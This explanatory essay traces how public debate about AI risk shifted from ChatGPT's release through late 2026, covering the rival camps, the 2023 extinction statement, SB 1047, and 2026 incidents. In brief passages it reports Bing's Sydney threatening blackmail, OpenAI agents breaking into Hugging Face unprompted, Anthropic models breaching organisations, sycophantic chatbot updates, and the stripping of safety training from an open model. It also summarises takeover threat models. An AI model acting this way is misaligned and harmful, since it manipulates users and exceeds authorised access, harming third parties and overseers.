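# How rapid AI progress changed public debate about AI risk, and how advocates can shape that debate

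## What ideas about AI risk compete for attention, and how can their spread be studied?

AI risk is any serious harm that people attribute to artificial intelligence. The term covers existing harms such as fraud and biased hiring software, as well as human extinction, which some researchers expect and others consider a fantasy. Public debate about AI risk widened abruptly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, members of the US Congress were calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

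People who worry about AI worry about different things, and some think that others' worries do harm. Their ideas compete for media coverage, money and legislation. An idea can succeed because it is true, because events seem to confirm it, or because someone profits from repeating it, and these cases are hard to tell apart without close study.

### The debate before ChatGPT

Stories about creations that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein* (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The modern argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called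 an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

For decades the idea stayed among futurists. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed it in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil based a much more optimistic forecast on it, which he dated to 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it.

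Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had changed his mind about the danger. According to the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he realised that alignment would be a problem because nobody had a way to make such a system pursue what people intend. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then set out the standard version of this concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine kinder. He also argued that very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. His example was a machine tasked with making as many paperclips as possible, which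 turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who tries to interfere.

Famous people spread the argument further than the philosophers could. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). In December of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). The next day, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened his scenario to the "Terminator" films. The comparison made the idea quick to explain, but it probably also led many readers to treat it as entertainment that required no action from them.

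### The ideas that compete

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now hold the bleakest version of the loss-of-control idea, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lays out their book's argument. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without understanding why those numbers work. This training rewards behaviour, and the system may come to produce that behaviour because of an odd inner drive. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories. A system far more capable than people would pursue its odd drive with the same indifference to its makers' purposes, and would win any conflict over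 it. The book compares this to playing a strong chess engine, which will predictably win even though its moves are unpredictable.

MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, shares the worry but has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The book's reviewer at Lawfare considers its thesis unproven, since it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Bareis and his co-authors object more fundamentally that nobody can verify or falsify such futures, only judge how plausible they are.

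Misuse is the opposite failure, in which the AI does what its user wants but the user intends serious harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has warned that advanced AI could help people create biological weapons, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Someone can consistently fear this and disagree with Yudkowsky about everything else.

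Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wants attention on AI's present harms. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over her paper on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) counts her among the "AI ethics" camp, whose members point to biased facial recognition, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Such harms are easy to demonstrate. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he asked a model to judge whether people were trustworthy from photographs of their faces alone, and found that racial bias often influenced its answers. This camp often also argues that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. Showing that the harms are real can't settle that claim, because it is about how attention works.

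Some of the loudest warnings about job loss from AI come from the American populist right. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, warns about both job loss and the political power of technology companies. AI could eliminate jobs without malfunctioning or being used maliciously, simply because employers find it cheaper than workers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replies that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed.

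People worried about AI concentrating power well before ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's first backers, including Musk, feared that AI would end up in Google's hands, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. More recently, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Andreessen's allies make a similar accusation, that warnings of doom are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. People who want more control over the industry and people who want less therefore share the same suspicion about motives.

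Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject predictions of both doom and utopia. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's decisions to adopt those products. Because the pace of each stage is limited, they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also call electricity a normal technology, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take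 basic precautions, but they stood by most of their distinctive claims.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Andreessen made the popular case in a 2023 blog post, "Why AI Will Save the World". Texas Public Radio's guide also places David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, close to this camp, and he adds the argument that regulation would hand the lead to China. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI world, told TechTarget that effective accelerationists could count even human extinction as a good outcome, because intelligence itself would advance.

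The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disputes about AI are usually disputes about what future AI will be able to do. That describes the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Narayanan quite well, but it fits the accelerationists poorly, since they generally expect extremely capable AI too and want it sooner. It also doesn't fit the complaint of someone whom a biased hiring program has rejected, which doesn't depend on what AI can do in 2030. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction in which people think AI is heading from the speed and scale they expect. This distinction allows for someone who accepts the direction but doubts the speed and scale.

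### Words for how ideas spread

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that passes from person to person by imitation. He wanted the word to sound like "gene" because he saw an analogy between the two. Copies of memes vary, some variants get copied more than others, and the successful ones need not be true or good for the people who carry them. The captioned pictures that people now call memes are a small subset. Memetics never became a science with agreed units, so the word is best used to prompt questions about who copied what from whom, and what changed on the way.

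Good's intelligence explosion is worth studying this way. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), opens with a reason to hurry: "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge turned the explosion into a possible catastrophe. By November 2026, Eryk Salvaggio was describing it as one of the promises of the AI boom. His essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is sceptical of companies' claims that AI is starting to build better AI. It quotes Good but stops just before his condition that the machine be docile.

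The words "memetic" and "mimetic" look alike but have different meanings. "Memetic" describes ideas that people copy, such as a slogan about the AI race that spreads from a speech to a headline. "Mimetic" describes imitation itself, especially the habit of wanting what others want, which the French theorist René Girard called mimetic desire. A company that builds a larger model because its rival is building one behaves mimetically. The refrain "we have to do this or China wins", which Bannon mocked in September 2026, is an example of both, because many people repeat it and its message is that we must copy China.

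Four more terms come from the study of politics. The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions that a politician can hold in public at a given time without serious political harm. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, posted a call for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her post shows that one politician thought the position was safe to take. It would be better evidence that the window is moving if colleagues in close races took the same position and kept their seats.

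Salience is how much attention people give an issue and how much it affects their votes, as distinct from what they think about it. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her but choose a candidate because of his position on rent.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a software platform, during a test. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Both events drew attention to loss of control, but they happened so close together that it is hard to tell how much of the uproar each one caused.

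Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI safety researchers largely treated the Hugging Face break-in as a crisis for alignment, while most security practitioners saw it as a result of OpenAI neglecting basic precautions. The first frame suggests that the problem will grow with the technology, and the second that OpenAI should have taken those precautions. Sociologists call the competition between such frames a "framing contest".

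### Four things that can change separately

"The debate has shifted" can mean that experts believe something new, that the media cover it more, that politicians are willing to say it publicly, or that the public believes it and votes on it. Each of these can change without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Researchers usually measure expert belief with surveys, which give a better picture than the statements of famous experts, though the results depend on who counts as an expert and who replies. People face other pressures when they speak publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, was describing technological change as gradual and manageable by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. He may have changed his mind twice, but we can't tell from his public words, as recorded by the New York Times.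 An anonymous questionnaire might show whether he did.

Academic papers are another, imperfect source of evidence about what experts think. Bareis and colleagues searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 entries and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Human-like and speculative conceptions of AI prevailed in these papers, and few considered politics or the power of large companies. But as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much of the argument about extinction takes place in blogs and books, so the sample leaves out many of the texts that persuaded people.

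Researchers study media coverage through content analysis, in which they collect a large body of text and classify it by hand or by computer. Gilardi and colleagues divide AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and a balanced view of risks. An earlier study by Fast and Horvitz covered thirty years of *The New York Times* and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites both studies and combines computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviews help because counting can show that a phrase became common but not what people were using it for. Neither method shows whether readers believed what they read.

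Speeches and bills show which ideas about AI risk politicians are willing to voice in public. Politicians sometimes repeat advocates' wording almost exactly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" that the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco, had published that year. Repeating a warning commits a politician to little. The same organisation helped to draft a Californian bill that would have made safety tests compulsory and companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A politician's silence about extinction is harder to interpret, because they may think the idea is nonsense or may be waiting for someone else to speak first.

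Polls and elections measure different aspects of public attitudes. Asking people whether AI is dangerous measures their opinion, while asking them to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, comes closer to measuring salience. Elections are the most demanding test, but their results are the hardest to interpret because a candidate who wins while promising to regulate AI has also made many other promises.

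Working out which of the four influenced the others requires dates as well as totals. If polls show fear of AI rising before newspapers start covering it, the coverage did not start the rise.

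## How did AI risk enter public debate in 2023, and why had it lost ground by 2025?

AI risk first rose in public debate in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Only two months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about the same risk.

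### From a chatbot to a call for a pause

Belief in AI catastrophe went mainstream gradually after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser see that a computer could write a passable essay, and many of the early worries were about cheating at school and false information. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post in which the Center for AI Safety announced the May statement, wrote that ChatGPT brought the idea that AI could be very capable into the Overton window, and the statement brought in the idea that it could be an existential danger. That account is more accurate than the one in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), which describes the believers in AI catastrophe as going mainstream "practically overnight" with ChatGPT's release.

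In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let testers hold long conversations with it. The bot, code-named Sydney, sent the journalist Kevin Roose messages professing love and urging him to leave his wife. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded it writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before it deleted its messages, according to a TIME article excerpted in *The Overton Window widens*, a catalogue of media coverage from that spring. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. The bot could not carry out its threats, so the episode was weak evidence of danger. But it persuaded technology journalists that a large company could release a system that behaved in ways the company had neither intended nor foreseen, a small-scale example of the alignment problem.

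OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor had scored near the bottom tenth, though researchers later disputed the percentile. The speed of improvement alarmed some politicians, but few of them clearly understood what was improving. The American senator Chris Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. When critics told him this was wrong, he replied that his point about the consequences stood. Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, called for a federal agency to regulate AI. A commenter on *The Overton Window widens* who listed such reactions could not name one American policymaker who had discussed existential risk.

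The Future of Life Institute then published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on sale.

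The letter's argument rests on four questions, about propaganda, jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its first footnote lists Gebru's paper on language models beside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Within days, Gebru and her co-authors publicly objected to being grouped with such work. Still, the letter's range of concerns helped to attract signatures. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who had quietly incorporated his own AI company in March.

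No leading lab announced a pause in response. But the letter made it respectable for professors with no connection to MIRI or LessWrong, the forum where people had long discussed worries about AI, to say that AI development should slow down.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about his prediction. Krueger (2023) recalls in *Facing AI extinction* that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter when asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The article plainly did not make Yudkowsky's proposal respectable in Washington. It may have made a six-month pause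 look moderate by comparison, but that is hard to show.

Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to laugh at. In March he told an interviewer that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. He also said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. On 1 May, news broke that he had left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. He had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT and was giving up a well-paid job, so it was hard to attribute his warning to ignorance or self-interest. He showed people who followed AI only through the news that a serious scientist could fear the technology.

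### Why the statement of May 2023 says "extinction"

The Center for AI Safety's statement, a single sentence of 22 words, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it appeared, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders were not among the signatories.

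The organisers' stated aims explain the choice of word fairly well. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that the statement aimed to open up discussion. The center went further in its announcement and said it hoped to move the Overton window. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" and told Roose that people inside and outside the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many had the same concerns in private.

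David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, later told a committee of Canada's parliament that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A taboo can persist even when most people privately disagree with it, because each of them thinks they are alone. A public list of signatories shows them they aren't, but only if the statement says what people were afraid to say. A statement about "serious risks from AI" would probably have attracted more signatures without breaking the taboo, since people were already talking about those.

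Hendrycks said the statement was kept to a single sentence because a list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message, and because one sentence could unite people who disagreed about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that he gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a simpler reason, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

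The same brevity drew the best criticism. A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to cause alarm, so the people who wrote it should say specifically what they feared. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, respected scientists who had signed but titled his reply *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* The sentence also gives no probability, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand or at nine in ten could both sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was just a marketing ploy.

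The sentence did, however, quickly change what people could say in public. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #14* that when a reporter again asked about extinction at the White House, "no one laughed". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and within about a week he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in the European Parliament in September.

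Governments still needed to decide which AI to worry about, and they settled on "frontier models", the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) traces how, over the summer of 2023, the phrase also came to mean a dangerous object in need of special oversight. In July, an influential paper proposed regulating such models, and four companies founded a Frontier Model Forum. Two months later, Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Wakefield, a geographer, is critical of these developments. She thinks AI has replaced climate change as the focus of apocalyptic feeling, and that both fears give experts a justification for restricting access. She does not discuss the category's practical appeal to governments, which could promise to act on AI while leaving alone nearly every company that used it.

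The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They listed as one source of the danger "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", using a phrase from online forums. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the same time, with staff who could test models. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

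### What happened on LessWrong

The people who had worried longest about loss of control were also changing what they wrote about. Researchers analysed 884 posts from LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The posts appeared under the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

They began by reading a small sample of posts closely and found two ways of framing the danger. Posts they called "abstract" are philosophical arguments about a future AI that destroys humanity through its own agency, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. "Tangible" posts are about what people could do with current systems, such as writing malware, and rely on experiments. In one example, the writers report removing the safety training from an open model for less than $200.

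To classify the rest, the researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each framing. A language model converted these sentences and the posts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A program then assigned each post to the framing whose sentences it resembled more. Three people also classified 40 posts by hand and then agreed on an answer for each, which the program matched 85 per cent of the time. Before that, pairs of these readers had agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time, so the framings can be told apart, but not always clearly.

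The share of posts classed as tangible rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 39.5 per cent after it. The researchers consider this an overestimate, because each post with mixed framing had to be assigned to a single category. When they measured how far each post leaned towards one framing, and kept only the posts that the program classified with the most confidence (a little over half), they found a moderate shift of 0.41 standard deviations. GPT-4's release was associated with a smaller shift of 0.29, which was no longer statistically significant when they raised the confidence threshold. ChatGPT came out only three and a half months before GPT-4, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

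This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't rule out that the forum was already heading that way. LessWrong's members also can't stand in for the public, or even for AI researchers. In the forum's own 2023 survey, the median respondent was 29, almost nine in ten were male at birth, and more than half worked in computing. The study can show how a group that already has a theory reacts to evidence. Most contributors wrote about both kinds of danger, so the forum had not split into camps, and about 60 per cent of posts were still mainly abstract after ChatGPT. But in the year when newspapers and prime ministers took up "extinction", members of the forum where much of that argument had developed were giving a growing share of their attention to misuse.

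### The retreat

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. But two of the directors who had removed him had links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded, on thin evidence, that believers in doom had tried to wreck a successful company. That belief hurt the case for taking AI risk seriously. The affair also showed that the board, which nominally had the power to stop OpenAI,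 could not even change its chief executive.

Accelerationists already had a reply. In October Marc Andreessen had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this a form of murder. Engineers and investors added "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their names on social media. The argument has some merit, because if AI is going to cure diseases, people will die if it is delayed. But it assumes that the AI won't kill everybody, which is what people worried about AI risk dispute. Still, it gave people building AI a moral reason to be proud of their work when some of the best-known scientists in the field were telling them to be frightened of it.

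The most direct test of the 2023 consensus was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and submit to annual audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them over a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

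Newsom objected to a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that it might give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it would burden large models even when they did harmless work. He had a point about small models, but those who feared loss of control would answer that size was the best available sign of the capabilities that worried them. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

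Companies could endorse the 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a priority without taking on any obligations, but SB 1047 would have subjected them to audits and lawsuits over the same concern. In May 2023, Altman had told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and had supported licences for the makers of the largest models. In August 2024, his company opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from Washington. In May 2025, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

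The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Its release made it easy to portray caution about AI as giving up the lead to China.

Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, opened his speech by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, and added that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing" about it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, though Britain said this was partly because the declaration did too little on security and global governance. Within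 days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its staff and most of its work, so the new name reflected what ministers thought it wise to say in public more than a change in what the institute did.

### GPT-5 and the "vibe shift"

Commentators had already noticed the change of mood. *Vibe shifts*, published shortly before Trump's inauguration in Air Street Press, the newsletter of an investor in AI companies, attributed it partly to campaigners' success. Governments now had safety institutes and companies submitted their models for testing, so people who had got much of what they wanted had less to protest about. It also argued that alarming results in safety research often depended on convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat in the real world, that the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons remained "more hypothetical than real", and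 that AI agents were too brittle for sophisticated crime. Deepfakes had not wrecked any elections. The remaining reasons were financial and political, as companies needed profits and knew that Trump was about to take office.

Air Street rejected the idea that safety had been a ploy to capture regulators. If it had been, the big companies should have welcomed SB 1047, which would have hurt their open-source competitors, but they fought it or worked to weaken it.

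GPT-5 seemed to settle the matter when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Altman had advertised it with a picture of the Death Star, but the launch presentation contained charts whose bars did not match their numbers, and the system for sending hard questions to a stronger version of the model failed on the first day. Users attached to an older model, GPT-4o, demanded it back and got it. Within two days of the release, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no company's AI was improving itself and leaving the rest behind.

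Rohit Krishnan, an essayist, wrote the fullest version of the argument in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. He thought GPT-5 was amazing, though he reported a general consensus that it "wasn't all that great". He argued that AI had kept improving and the predicted disasters had not arrived. Companies had trained models beyond the size that governments once treated as dangerous, some with very little safety training, and there had been no "worldwide Pentagon hacks". Businesses were finding AI slow to adopt, and it was "beginning to feel like regular IT". He also argued that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody buys unsafe products such as cars that explode.

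The two arguments fared differently. The first was that progress had slowed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. That was about five minutes for GPT-4. METR's first estimate was two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, in line with the earlier trend, and nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The tasks are tidier than most real work, but a stall should still have shown up in the results, and it did not. GPT-5 disappointed people partly because OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, and users compared it with the latest of those. By July 2026 even Wakefield, who wants fewer guardrails, was writing that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had felt to many people since December like "first contact".

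Later events gave mixed support to Krishnan's argument that capable AI was turning out to be harmless. Air Street was right about the 2024 elections and right that the new administration would care little about safety, at least through 2025. Its claim about agents proved least accurate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers broke into only a few, and some security researchers wanted more evidence than Anthropic published. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was harder to dismiss, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack it. It fell far short of a worldwide Pentagon hack, though that was a very high bar for Krishnan to set. Engineers do make products safe after they fail, but this failure reached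 another company before the engineers noticed it.

The prediction about biological weapons remains open. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened the safeguards on their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help an amateur make such a weapon, but this falls short of showing that they would. Krishnan was also largely right that businesses adopt AI only as fast as they usually change, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued before him.

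The claim that failed outright was about the debate itself, in which Krishnan sensed "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". A year later, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported an online panic after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios wrote that millions of people had "discovered" that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The most famous of those researchers had said so on front pages in May 2023, so either the first wave reached fewer people than it seemed to at the time, or those people forgot it.

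### What kept the idea alive in 2025

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In it, a fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. The agents build better agents, until people can no longer follow the work or tell that the newest AI has goals of its own. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it races China, the AI releases a biological weapon, and drones kill the few survivors. *AI 2027* added dates and specific jobs to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which made the idea possible to discuss in a policy meeting. In May, three months after his speech in Paris, Vance said he had read it. The dates are also its weak point, and in November Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat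 more slowly than in the story and that his best guess was now around 2030.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out, and it became a bestseller. Much of its case was more than a decade old, and the same argument had drawn laughter at the White House in 2023. But the book won praise from some new readers, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan recommended it even though he said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction.

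Reports about chatbots probably reached more people than either text. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself and discussed methods with him. Newspapers described users who had become delusional after weeks of conversation. Krishnan thought the worry about "chatbot psychosis" was overblown, since it was far from widespread. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The figures don't show how many of them would have been ill anyway, so both sides could cite them as evidence.

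None of this is loss of control in Yudkowsky's sense, but *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* argued that such products had already, "in a sense, gone rogue", and that the doomers' underlying concerns had become harder to dismiss. The connection to those concerns is real, though looser than that wording suggests. OpenAI had not intended its product to flatter people into delusion, and in April it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. A parent with no view about superintelligence could still see the general problem, which was that a company did not fully control what it was selling.

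By the autumn of 2025 the industry's backers had set up political committees to fight regulation. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released another open letter, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the May 2023 statement, did not. In 2023 they had only had to agree that a danger mattered, whereas signing this letter would have meant supporting a ban on something that OpenAI, at least, had said it was trying to build.

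## Which advances and failures changed the debate in 2026?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post asking for AI development to slow down. They asked for much less than the prohibition proposed in a statement a year earlier, which neither company's leader had signed. But their request was a large change from May 2025, when OpenAI's Sam Altman opposed requiring government approval for new models. In between, AI systems became far better at hacking, mathematics and AI research, and some broke into computers that their developers had never meant them to access.

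The table lists the main events and the reactions to them. The last column is a judgement, because nobody surveyed the same people before and after each event.

| Date in 2026 | What the AI did | Who reacted | What gained or lost credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in widely used software | Anthropic withheld it from the public; forecasters raised their estimates | Lost: the claim that AI agents are too brittle for sophisticated hacking |
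| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI paused some training; METR investigated | Gained: the claim that AI can act against its developer's intentions outside a laboratory |
| July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations | Anthropic halted some cyber tests | Gained: fear of loss of control, and the rival view that companies neglect basic precautions |
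| September | GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking and beat several hard benchmarks | OpenAI restricted access; Gary Marcus denied that it was human-level AI | Lost: the claim that progress had stalled |
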